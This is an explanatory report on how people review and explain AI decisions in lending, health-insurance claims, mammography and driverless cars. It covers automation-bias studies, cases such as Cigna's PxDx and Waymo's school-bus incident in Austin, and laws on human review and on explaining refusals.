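| She reviews only the 2,000 least certain cases, which contain 300 of the 500 errors | 4.1% |
| The same, and the extra time per case lets her catch 60% of the errors among them | 3.5% |
| She reviews every case as before, but the AI errs in only 2% | 3.2% |

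The last row shows the risk of buying a better AI but keeping the same review process. The AI alone would be wrong in 2% of cases, and the reviewer now adds more errors than she corrects. With her catch rate and overturn rate, she helps only if the AI errs in more than about 4.8% of cases.

A nurse who checks an AI's recommendations may catch a smaller share of its errors as the AI improves. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Similarly, a nurse who has confirmed 200 correct recommendations in a row is looking for an error she rarely sees.

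*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding AI tended to improve results when people alone did better than the AI alone, but adding people tended to worsen results when the AI alone did better.

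The formula counts all mistakes equally, but some are often more harmful than others. Suppose a health insurer's nurse reviews only the 1,000 cases in which the tool recommends denial, and 130 of those recommendations are wrong. With the same catch and overturn rates, she restores care to 52 patients who are entitled to it, and the insurer pays for 17 treatments that the policy doesn't cover. The review is worthwhile, partly because errors are more common among the recommended denials than in the whole caseload and partly because an unnecessary payment does less harm than a week without care.

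### Five arrangements

Organisations can bring in a person at different points, or design the system to stop without one.

| Arrangement | How it works | What it needs | Where it is usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before effect | The AI makes a recommendation, and nothing happens until a person agrees | Enough time, the underlying file and authority to disagree | Denials of health claims; mammograms read by one radiologist |
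| Independent second reading | A person judges the case without seeing the first judgement | A recorded judgement and a rule for settling disagreements | European breast screening, traditionally with two radiologists |
| Review of selected cases | Outputs take effect unless a rule sends the case to a person | A rule that finds likely errors, and random checks of the rest | Loan applications near the cutoff; unusual motor claims |
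| Remote assistance | The system asks a distant person for help while it operates | A system that knows when to ask and can wait safely, and a person with a clear view | Driverless taxis |
| Automatic fallback | The system stops or hands over when it can't continue safely | Reliable detection of trouble, and a state that really is safe | Driverless taxis |

A reviewer can catch more errors by judging a case independently than by approving an AI's answer, because she hasn't seen an answer that could sway her. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 20% of cancers and an AI misses 15%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same cancer only 3% of the time. But if she sees the AI's scores first, and low scores reassure her about half of the cancers that the AI missed and she would have caught, the combined miss rate rises to 9%. Real misses are never quite unrelated, since a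 faint cancer is hard for everyone, but it still matters whether she reads the scan before seeing the scores.

Reviewing only selected cases saves the most work, but it misses errors in the cases that aren't selected. A lender that sends only applications near the cutoff to a loan officer will never review one where the model was confident and wrong, so it also needs to send some confident cases at random. The MASAI trial combined these arrangements, with a second radiologist reading only the images with the top score.

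A fallback for an AI system must itself be safe. A car can usually pull over, and a screening service can send images the AI can't process to two radiologists. A health insurer can keep paying until a nurse has read the file. Lending has no real equivalent, because a delay can make the applicant lose the flat she wanted to rent or buy. The best a lender can do is pass the application quickly to someone who can decide it.

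These arrangements deal with single cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that oversight often also needs people who watch results over weeks and can have the system changed, and others who enforce legal and contractual duties. If 10 nurses each correct three stop dates for rural patients, they have helped 30 people, but someone has to look at all 30 corrections together to see that the tool is wrong about rural patients.

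### Radiologists and wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists. The radiologists sorted mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions supposedly from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

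| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers were right only 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, a rough figure because the group had only five members. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a good commercial tool's would be. This could bias the result in either direction, because frequent mistakes might make readers suspicious and rare ones might make them less careful.

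Later findings are more mixed. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI, and found that experience did not reliably predict who would benefit. In a 2025 reader study, Gommers and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI support, the radiologists' AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97, and eye tracking showed that they looked longer at the areas with cancer. This helps when the AI marks the right place, but radiologists who follow the marks may spend less time on tissue the AI wrongly left unmarked.

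Explaining the AI's advice is a popular way to help reviewers catch its errors, but the evidence that it works is poor. In *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood et al., 2024), 220 physicians received advice on chest X-rays, with either the suspicious area marked or comparison images from typical cases. Marking the area made correct advice more persuasive, and physicians were 93% accurate with it, compared with 85% for the comparison images. It did not help them reject wrong advice, since their accuracy then was 24% with the marked area and 26% with the comparison images.

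### Cigna's PxDx

Some reviewers may not look at the case at all, which is a separate problem from automation bias. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system that the American health insurer Cigna used to compare the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two didn't match Cigna's list of accepted combinations, a company doctor could deny the claim as part of a batch, without opening the medical file. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

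The doctors spent about 100 hours in total on roughly 300,000 denials. If it takes two minutes to open a file and read the relevant page, they could have read at most 3,000 files in that time, or 1% of the denials.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple code-matching software rather than AI, that it sped up payment for routine, low-cost tests, and that the check took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. The last point is a good one, since a wrong bill can be corrected later. But whether PxDx counts as AI makes no difference to the quality of the review, because either way the doctors were signing off on decisions the matching rules had made.

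### The remote agent in Austin

In the Austin case, a person did answer the question, but got it wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

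Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

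In the formula, this counts as a correct output that a reviewer overturned. It was also an odd use of remote assistance, because the car had already stopped safely and could have waited until the bus retracted its stop arms.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's human agents respond when a car requests information, and that the car can reject their advice. The agents do not watch the cars, and about 70 are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000. Gaube and colleagues note that people are bad at long periods of passive monitoring, which is a good reason not to have them watch all the time. But because the agents respond only to requests, they can prevent only the mistakes that the car detects it might be about to make.

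*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to seven companies, found that none of them would disclose how often their autonomous vehicles request help from remote staff. Staffing figures don't reveal this either. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, so if every request took a minute, 70 agents could handle about one request for every six miles driven, but the actual rate of requests could be anywhere below that.

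All seven companies told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin car followed it. The senator's office asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Half of Waymo's agents work abroad and need only a local licence, but this one was in Michigan. Waymo says the typical one-way delay for its American agents is about 150 milliseconds. That delay matters if a child runs into the road, but it can hardly explain a wrong answer about a stationary bus. It would be more useful to know how clearly the agent could see the bus's lights and how long the agent looked.

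Waymo told CBS News that it was confident its cars did better around school buses than human drivers (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). The five other vehicles make this plausible, but checking it would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered. Waymo had recalled its software over school buses a month earlier, and regulators are now examining whether the fix worked.

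A better arrangement would reflect how much the two possible mistakes differ in harm. A wrong "yes" from the agent keeps the car waiting for perhaps half a minute, while a wrong "no" can kill a child. Waymo could therefore let a single agent keep the car waiting but require two to send it past a possible school bus. If each agent wrongly said "no" once in 100 times, and their errors were independent, both would do so once in 10,000. Their errors would be less independent if they saw the same blurred picture, so the car should also stay stopped while its own cameras detect flashing lights.

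### What the law asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

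The Act doesn't require a person to check every output of a loan scorecard or a mammography tool. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the way the deployer uses it. This flexibility is sensible because some human reviews achieve little. But the Act doesn't specify how many errors an overseer should catch, and making radiologists aware of automation bias may not help them notice when it affects their own reading.

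American rules for health insurers concentrate on who may deny care. Under a federal rule for Medicare Advantage that has applied since 2024, insurers must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. A physician or other suitable health professional with relevant expertise must review a denial before the insurer issues it. In guidance from February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare said that an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need nursing-facility care but can't end the care on that prediction alone. It has to reassess the patient. (Patients have sued over a tool of this type called nH Predict.)

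California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, similarly allows only a licensed physician or a licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer cannot avoid it by calling its system simple. An insurer must also base its decision on the patient's own history, not just on group data.

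An insurer that let software end a patient's care by itself would break both rules. The rules are less effective against a doctor who signs whatever the software recommends, because he has the right licence and neither rule sets a minimum time per file or requires the insurer to measure how many wrongful denials he catches. An inspector could still use time records like Cigna's to show that he can't have considered each patient's circumstances.

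Under Colorado's SB 26-189, a person can ask for meaningful human review after an adverse outcome, as far as this is "commercially reasonable". According to Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026), the reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The law largely leaves out insurers and hospitals, so among the four sectors this mostly affects lenders.

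PYMNTS reports that the adopted rules also spell out when a company may refuse a request. Under the August draft, as the law firm Seyfarth describes it, a company would weigh several factors, including how severe and reversible the harm is, how useful it would be to look at the primary evidence, the company's size, and the cost of review. No single factor would be decisive. The company would have 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to complete the review, and would suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime where possible. It would also have to record the reviewer's qualifications, the evidence and the reasons for the result.

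National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026) reports that Colorado's August draft rules stressed the independence of the review. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the state refined the human review duties in October, so lenders should rely on the adopted text for deadlines and grounds for refusal.

A large lender would struggle to justify refusing reviews because of their cost. If it turned down 10,000 people in Colorado and 300 asked for a review, the reviews would take 100 hours at 20 minutes each. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent the same amount of time on 300,000 claims. A small lender with only one qualified reviewer would find it harder to make a review independent than to find time for it, because that person may have made the original decision.

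### Green's objection

Ben Green argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that rules like these can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and explanations don't reliably help.

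If that is right, a requirement for human oversight is worse than useless, because it lets an agency adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise justify, on the grounds that a person will catch the mistakes. The agency and the supplier can then blame that person for the mistakes she misses. Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it is appropriate for the task and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

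There is evidence that people can catch errors in the right conditions. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied an American child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. The staff followed the recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They did not know about the fault, but they had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they could compare the score with other information. Cigna's doctors had no such information to compare with if they didn't open the file.

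Reed and colleagues accept that people who approve an AI's suggestions may come to rubber-stamp them, and hold regulated firms responsible for preventing this through training and organisation. In principle, this answers the worry about blame, because a firm can't shift responsibility to the nurse who approved the suggestion, but it doesn't show that training works.

Gaube and colleagues agree that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, and they judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Organisations use their template to write down the task, the overseers' skills and authority, the signals they receive, and what they can do in response. The researchers applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

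It is better to find that gap while filling in the template than after a bad decision. But the trials only tested whether people could complete the template and learn something from it, and the main text doesn't report any reduction in errors. A company could fill in every box and still have a reviewer who catches 40% of errors and introduces nearly as many new ones. The template therefore doesn't provide the evidence Green demands.

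Green's demand seems right for private companies too, and they can meet it. The MASAI trial tested radiologists and AI together, so its results are evidence about the whole arrangement rather than the software alone. An insurer can run a smaller test on its own files. The requirement for public approval is harder to apply to a private lender, which has no voters, but a regulator could ask to see the same kind of evidence before the lender relies on human review as a safeguard.

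### A design checklist

The items below apply to a claims nurse, a radiologist, a loan officer or a remote agent, with different numbers for each.

1. **Time per case.** Time some careful reviews of typical cases and set the workload to match. If a nursing-facility file takes 12 minutes, a nurse with seven working hours can review 35 a day. If she closes 90, a manager should find out how.

2. **Information seen before the AI's output.** Let the reviewer read the file and record a judgement first, then show her the output and let her change her mind. If this takes too long, do it for a random tenth of cases. The record may also have legal value. National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026) describes a proposed standard under which it would help a company to show that the AI had not materially influenced the decision.

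3. **Authority.** Make it as easy to disagree as to agree. If the nurse has to write a justification when she overrides the tool, she should have to write one when she follows it. Her pay and targets shouldn't depend on how often she agrees, and she needs to know whom to call if the tool itself seems faulty.

4. **Seeded test cases.** Mix in cases with a known answer and a deliberately wrong AI output. Airport security does something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If a reviewer catches 40 of 100 seeded errors, her true catch rate is probably between 30% and 50%. Add cases with correct outputs too, to find out how many she wrongly overturns. The seeds also keep errors from becoming so rare that she stops expecting them. The software must prevent them from taking effect, so that no real patient loses care because of a test.

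5. **Override rates, read in both directions.** A high rate is as ambiguous as a low one, since it can mean a poor tool or a reviewer who distrusts a good one. Count changes in the person's favour separately from changes against her, and check a sample of both. The reviewer at the start of this section overrides 3.9% of the AI's outputs, and almost half of her overrides are mistakes. Another reviewer with the same override rate, all of it justified, would cut the final error rate to 1.1%.

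## Explaining decisions and handling challenges to them

The people affected by a decision can catch errors too. An applicant refused credit knows whether the card debt in her file is hers, and a patient knows whether she can climb the stairs at home. To use that knowledge, they need to know what led to the decision and who can change it.

People need explanations of AI decisions for different reasons. A radiologist wants to know whether to trust a high score on one image, a model validator looks for faults that affect many cases, and a crash investigator tries to establish what caused a particular crash. An explanation that helps one may be useless to the others, so an organisation should decide who an explanation is for before choosing how to produce it.

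| Purpose | What the explanation has to provide | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Let a person correct or contest a decision | The facts used, the main reasons, and a route to someone who can change the result | Loans and insurance claims |
| Let a user judge a single output | Evidence that she can check against the case within seconds | Radiology |
| Let an investigator establish a cause | A sequence of events that someone can replay | Driverless cars |
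| Let a validator find faults | Patterns across many cases | All four, before release and after changes |

### Principal reasons for refusing a loan

American lenders have had to explain refusals for decades. Regulation B entitles a refused applicant to the specific, principal reasons for the decision. Under its wording, which BankersOnline reproduces, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or that the refusal followed its internal policy.

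The CFPB's official commentary on the regulation says that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored, and that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. If the applicant left out information she could have provided, the CFPB lets the lender give incompleteness as the reason.

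Choosing the principal reasons is hard, even for a simple scorecard that adds up points. In this invented example, the pass mark is 75 and the applicant scores 45.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Gap to the average applicant | Gap to applicants who barely passed | Gap to the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of her card limits in use (utilisation) | 10 | 20 (from 30) | 12 (from 22) | 40 (from 50) |
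| Age of her credit file | 20 | 5 (from 25) | 10 (from 30) | 45 (from 65) |
| Recent applications for credit (inquiries) | 15 | 13 (from 28) | 9 (from 24) | 15 (from 30) |

With the same applicant and scorecard, the order of reasons changes with the baseline. The order is utilisation, inquiries, file age when measured from the average applicant, and file age, utilisation, inquiries when measured from the maximum.

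The commentary accepts as a baseline either the average of all applicants or the average of those at or slightly above the pass mark. It also accepts other methods that produce substantially similar results. A lender that measured from the maximum would put file age first here, and would have trouble defending its notice. The maximum is also a poor baseline because it favours whichever factor has the most points available, even if hardly anyone earns them.

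The two accepted baselines also produce different reasons. If the lender gives only two, it would cite utilisation and inquiries under one baseline, and utilisation and file age under the other. Both notices would be accurate, but the applicant presumably wants to know what separates her from people who got the loan, and comparing her with applicants who barely passed shows this more directly. Listing all three reasons would avoid the problem here, but that is harder to do with a scorecard of 12 factors.

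### Shapley values

Many learned models don't add up points, so lenders can't read off how much each factor lowered an applicant's score. They can instead use Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the difference between the applicant's estimate and a baseline among the inputs. The calculation starts at the baseline, switches the inputs one at a time to the applicant's values and records how much each switch changes the estimate. It repeats this for every possible order of the inputs and averages the changes for each input.

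Suppose a model estimates a default risk of 4% for someone with low utilisation and an old credit file. High utilisation alone raises the estimate to 8%, and a new file alone raises it to 6%, but the applicant has both, and together they raise it to 20%.

| Order of switching | Added by utilisation | Added by file age |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation first | 4 points | 12 points |
| File age first | 14 points | 2 points |
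| Average (the Shapley value) | 9 points | 7 points |

The two values add up to 16 percentage points, the whole difference between 4% and 20%. For a scorecard that simply adds up points, the Shapley values measured from the average applicant are the same as the gaps to the average in the earlier example.

Shapley values depend on the baseline in the same way. If the lender compares this applicant with someone who also has a new file but low utilisation, the estimate rises from 6% to 20%. All 14 points are now attributed to utilisation and none to file age. A lender that wants to use Shapley values in its notices should therefore fix the baseline in advance, and one of the two groups in the CFPB's commentary is an obvious choice.

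The calculation can also involve people who couldn't exist, such as someone with a one-year-old credit file and a ten-year-old mortgage. Nothing in the training data shows what the model should estimate for them. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) similarly objects that one version of the method relies heavily on the model's predictions for people very unlike the applicant.

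### Reasons and advice

A reason describes what lowered the applicant's score, but not necessarily what she should do about it. In the scorecard example, she needs 30 more points, and even a perfect score on inquiries, the second reason on the first list, would add only 15. A much older credit file would get her the loan, but that would take years. The only practical advice is to pay down her cards until utilisation earns 40 points. Even that may fail if the lender has changed the scorecard by the time she applies again.

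A lender can give an applicant the correct reason for a refusal and still give her the wrong advice. If she was refused mainly because of high credit utilisation, but the card debt belongs to someone else with the same name, she shouldn't pay it. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse, which accepts the decision and looks for a way to change the next one, from contesting, which starts from the possibility that the decision was wrong. A lender that offers only advice on changing the next decision steers people away from finding its mistakes.

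### The CFPB's withdrawn circulars

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars on explaining credit refusals that involve complex models. The first said that lenders had to give specific reasons even if their model was too complicated to explain. The second warned them against ticking the nearest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real one. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

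Lenders still had a statutory duty to give reasons for refusing credit after the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Act* adds that the withdrawal notice contains no criticism of the reasoning in any of the documents, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* reports that the withdrawals are not necessarily final. Greenberg Traurig's list of the core changes that the CFPB made to Regulation B in 2026 doesn't include any change to this duty. A lender that can't identify the principal reasons for a model's refusals therefore still can't lawfully write the notice it owes applicants.

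The applicant's rights and next steps depend on where the lender got its information. PYMNTS gives the example of a rental history. If it came from a credit bureau, she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes, which the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. If the landlord supplied it directly, she generally has to ask the lender in writing what kind of information it received. The second route is slower and tells her less, although the same missed rent payment may have cost her the loan in either case.

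### European rights to an explanation

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gave people a right to an explanation of a particular decision or only to general information about the system. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question on 27 February 2025 in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. She wanted to know how the company had reached it.

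The Court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person affected can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither handing over the algorithm nor listing every step of the calculation meets that standard. The Court suggested telling her how far the result would have changed with different data. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

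This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, which since the SCHUFA ruling can include a score that a lender relies on heavily. The revised Consumer Credit Directive goes further and covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. Its rules apply from 20 November 2026 through national laws. Applicants can ask for a person to intervene, get a clear explanation, give their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender therefore can't avoid these duties by having a loan officer approve each refusal.

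Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It applies to the high-risk uses in Annex III, with one exception, and only where no other EU law already provides the right. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) concludes that Article 86 adds nothing to the credit directive in credit scoring. This is probably right, since the directive already requires an explanation of the logic and its effect on the decision. The right may also have little practical effect before December 2027, when the postponed high-risk duties start to apply.

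These rights leave gaps in the other sectors. Annex III doesn't list mammography tools or driverless cars, and it apparently doesn't cover a private insurer's claims tool either. A patient whose private insurer stops paying for care could rely on the GDPR only if the software in effect made the decision. Otherwise, she would depend on her contract and national insurance law.

### Colorado's 30-day notice

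Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a deployer has 30 days after an adverse decision to send the person:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the part the technology played in it
- simple instructions for finding out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
- an explanation of her rights to correct wrong data and to ask for human review

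Colorado's August draft rules required deployers to give the principal reasons for a decision, which the statute itself doesn't require. National Law Review reports that deployers would have to state these reasons "with specificity" and would break the rules if they couldn't explain them accurately. They would also have to name each source of data, including the original source of data supplied by a broker. Mondaq notes that the draft required further explanation when a decision relied on a risk score, an inference or missing information. Colorado has since adopted its rules, so lenders need to check which of these duties remain.

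A lender can combine the state and federal notices if the result satisfies both laws. The statute suggests adding a brief statement that says the lender used the technology and explains how to get more information. A combined notice also seems best for applicants, because someone who receives two letters about one refusal may read neither carefully.

The right to correction covers facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant can therefore make the lender remove another person's debt from her file, but she can't demand a higher score just because she thinks she is reliable.

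### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that standard explanations can't show that a particular decision was wrong. Suppose an applicant learns that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. This may reveal a fault in the model, but nearly all models make mistakes somewhere, and the decision on her actual application could still be right. The researchers prove that this limit holds for three common types of explanation, even when the applicant's intuitions about how lending should work are correct.

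The earlier example of two groups of loan applicants supports them. The scorecard's risk estimates were exactly right, yet 304 of the 400 people it refused in group A would have repaid. No explanation of the scorecard could have distinguished them from the 96 who would have defaulted, because all 400 had the same estimated risk.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. The first is wrong information about the applicant. The second is relevant information that the model doesn't use, such as that she was in hospital when she missed three payments. The third is disagreement between equally good models. If a lender trains 100 equally good versions of its model, and 60 refuse her and 40 approve her, at least 40 of them must be wrong about her.

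Disagreement between models seems the weakest ground for reversing a decision. Models will disagree about applicants near any cutoff. If the lender approved all of them, it would in effect lower the cutoff, and the models would then disagree about a new set of applicants. Disagreement is still a good reason to have a person review the application, and lenders that search for less discriminatory models already have the alternative models they need to measure it.

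Wrong information is the easiest ground for a challenge to prove, but popular types of explanation are bad at exposing it. A counterfactual explanation states what change would have reversed the decision, such as an income $5,000 higher. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) consider this an inefficient way to find errors in the data. If a lender recorded an applicant's income as $32,000 when she earns $42,000, the counterfactual wouldn't show her the mistake. She would see it at once if the notice gave the recorded income.

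Huang and Grote would also let applicants test a limited number of their own changes in the model. This applicant could enter $42,000 and find out whether the mistake was the reason she was denied the loan. Without a limit, a competitor could copy the model by querying it enough times, and a dishonest applicant could search for the easiest lie that would get the loan approved. The limit would have to be high enough to let applicants correct several mistakes at once.

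Górski has a different objection to technical explanations. He thinks they can create a "regulatory fiction", in which a lender complies formally but tells the applicant nothing useful. An applicant who is told that her age contributed 40% to the refusal still doesn't know whether the lender was allowed to consider it. He wants lenders to justify the decision by connecting the facts of her case to legal and procedural rules.

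Percentages alone aren't enough to explain a decision, but a justification alone would be worse. A lender could refuse someone because of her age and then write a plausible justification based on her income. She would never learn that her age had counted, so she would never challenge it. She needs to know both the factors that affected the result and the lender's grounds for using them. The CFPB helps protect her by insisting that lenders give the factors they actually scored.

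An explanation rarely proves that a decision was wrong, but it can show the applicant what to check. A lender can help by printing the recorded value beside each reason ("utilisation: 92% of your card limits") and providing an address for corrections and new evidence. This costs much less than most explanation software.

### What heat maps show

In radiology, the best-known explanations are heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output. A common method, Grad-CAM, uses a late layer of the neural network, which represents the image as a coarse grid. It estimates how much the patterns in each cell raised the output, then stretches the result over the original image. If the grid is 10 by 10 and the image shows an area 20 centimetres wide, each cell is two centimetres wide, which is larger than many cancers found at screening.

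Heat maps may highlight roughly the right region but miss its outline. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Grad-CAM was generally the best at locating disease, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap was widest for small or complicated shapes, where a reader would most want help.

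A saliency map can also look convincing without reflecting what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's internal values with random numbers. Some methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps couldn't have reflected what the network had learned. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) ran this check and others on eight methods, using medical images. One of the other checks was whether two separately trained versions of a model gave similar maps. All eight methods failed at least one check.

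Developers train many mammography tools, by contrast, to locate suspicious areas, often using outlines drawn by radiologists. The marks are therefore part of the tool's output, and a hospital can test them against biopsies. Arun and colleagues also found that networks trained to locate disease located it better than heat maps did. When a supplier advertises "explainable" marks, a hospital should ask whether they are heat maps or come from a tool trained to locate disease.

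Prinster and colleagues found that even a good mark may not help a radiologist reject bad advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar result from an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute breathing failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. Some saw predictions from deliberately biased models, one of which diagnosed pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over.

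| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps reduced the clinicians' 11-point loss from the biased models by about two points, which could easily be chance. These clinicians were mostly hospital doctors rather than radiologists, who might notice an odd map more often. But the evidence doesn't support treating heat maps as a patient safeguard.

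Heat maps are more useful to validators than to clinicians, because validators can look at thousands of them without a patient waiting. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined models that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Heat maps highlighted text markers and other features outside the lungs, which differed between the sources of the positive and negative images. A validator who sees this can test whether the model relies on the markers by covering them and running it again.

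If a woman doubts her cancer screening result, a second radiologist who reads her images without seeing the first result can help her more than an explanation of the model's inner workings. The explanation wouldn't tell her whether she has cancer.

### Reconstructing a crash

An explanation of a driverless car's behaviour becomes useful after an incident, when investigators want to prevent another one and the victim wants to know who is responsible. Unlike the notice of principal reasons that a lender sends to a rejected applicant, it comes too late for the victim to change the outcome.

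A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows why investigators need a record of the whole sequence of a system's decisions. In March 2018, a test car with Uber's driving system hit a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road at night. The NTSB found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it never predicted her path across the road. When it did detect the danger, a feature designed to prevent false alarms delayed braking by one second, and the safety driver was looking at a phone.

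The fault was in how the system connected one moment to the next, so a heat map of any single camera image would not have shown it. Investigators can find such faults by replaying the recorded sensor data through the same software and changing one thing at a time. For example, they might have the software keep the woman's earlier positions and see whether the car brakes. The replay can show when the software would have begun to brake, but not how other road users would have reacted.

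A reconstruction of an incident also has to cover what people and companies did. In Tempe, the NTSB's findings covered Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of test drivers as well as the software. In Austin, the record of what the remote agent saw matters as much as how the car classified the bus. Injured people usually get this evidence through an official report or a lawsuit, which can take more than a year. That would be far too long for someone refused a loan, but the delay does less harm when the purpose is to establish a cause.

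### Challenging a health insurer

When a health insurer stops paying for a patient's stay in a nursing facility, its reason has to refer to her and her policy. "Patients like you usually leave after 17 days" may accurately describe the model's logic, but it doesn't show that she no longer needs care. Her doctor could dispute a more specific reason, such as "You can walk 50 metres with a frame and no longer need daily therapy." Górski's demand for a justification makes more sense here than in lending, because the insurer has promised to pay for covered care, while a loan applicant usually has no right to the loan.

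Medicare patients normally get a notice at least two days before payment for a nursing facility ends. To use the fast appeal to an independent reviewer, they have to call by noon on the day before payment ends. Someone recovering from a broken hip may therefore have about a day to understand the notice, reach her doctor and decide whether to appeal. If she loses, she may have to pay for the days she stayed after coverage ended.

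(A motor claimant has it much easier. If the offer is too low, her garage's estimate is better evidence than any explanation of the image model.)

The best-known lawsuit over such decisions concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used the tool in place of doctors' judgement, that it pressed staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. If the 1% target applied to each patient, a stay predicted to last 17 days could vary by only about four hours, leaving little room for human judgement.

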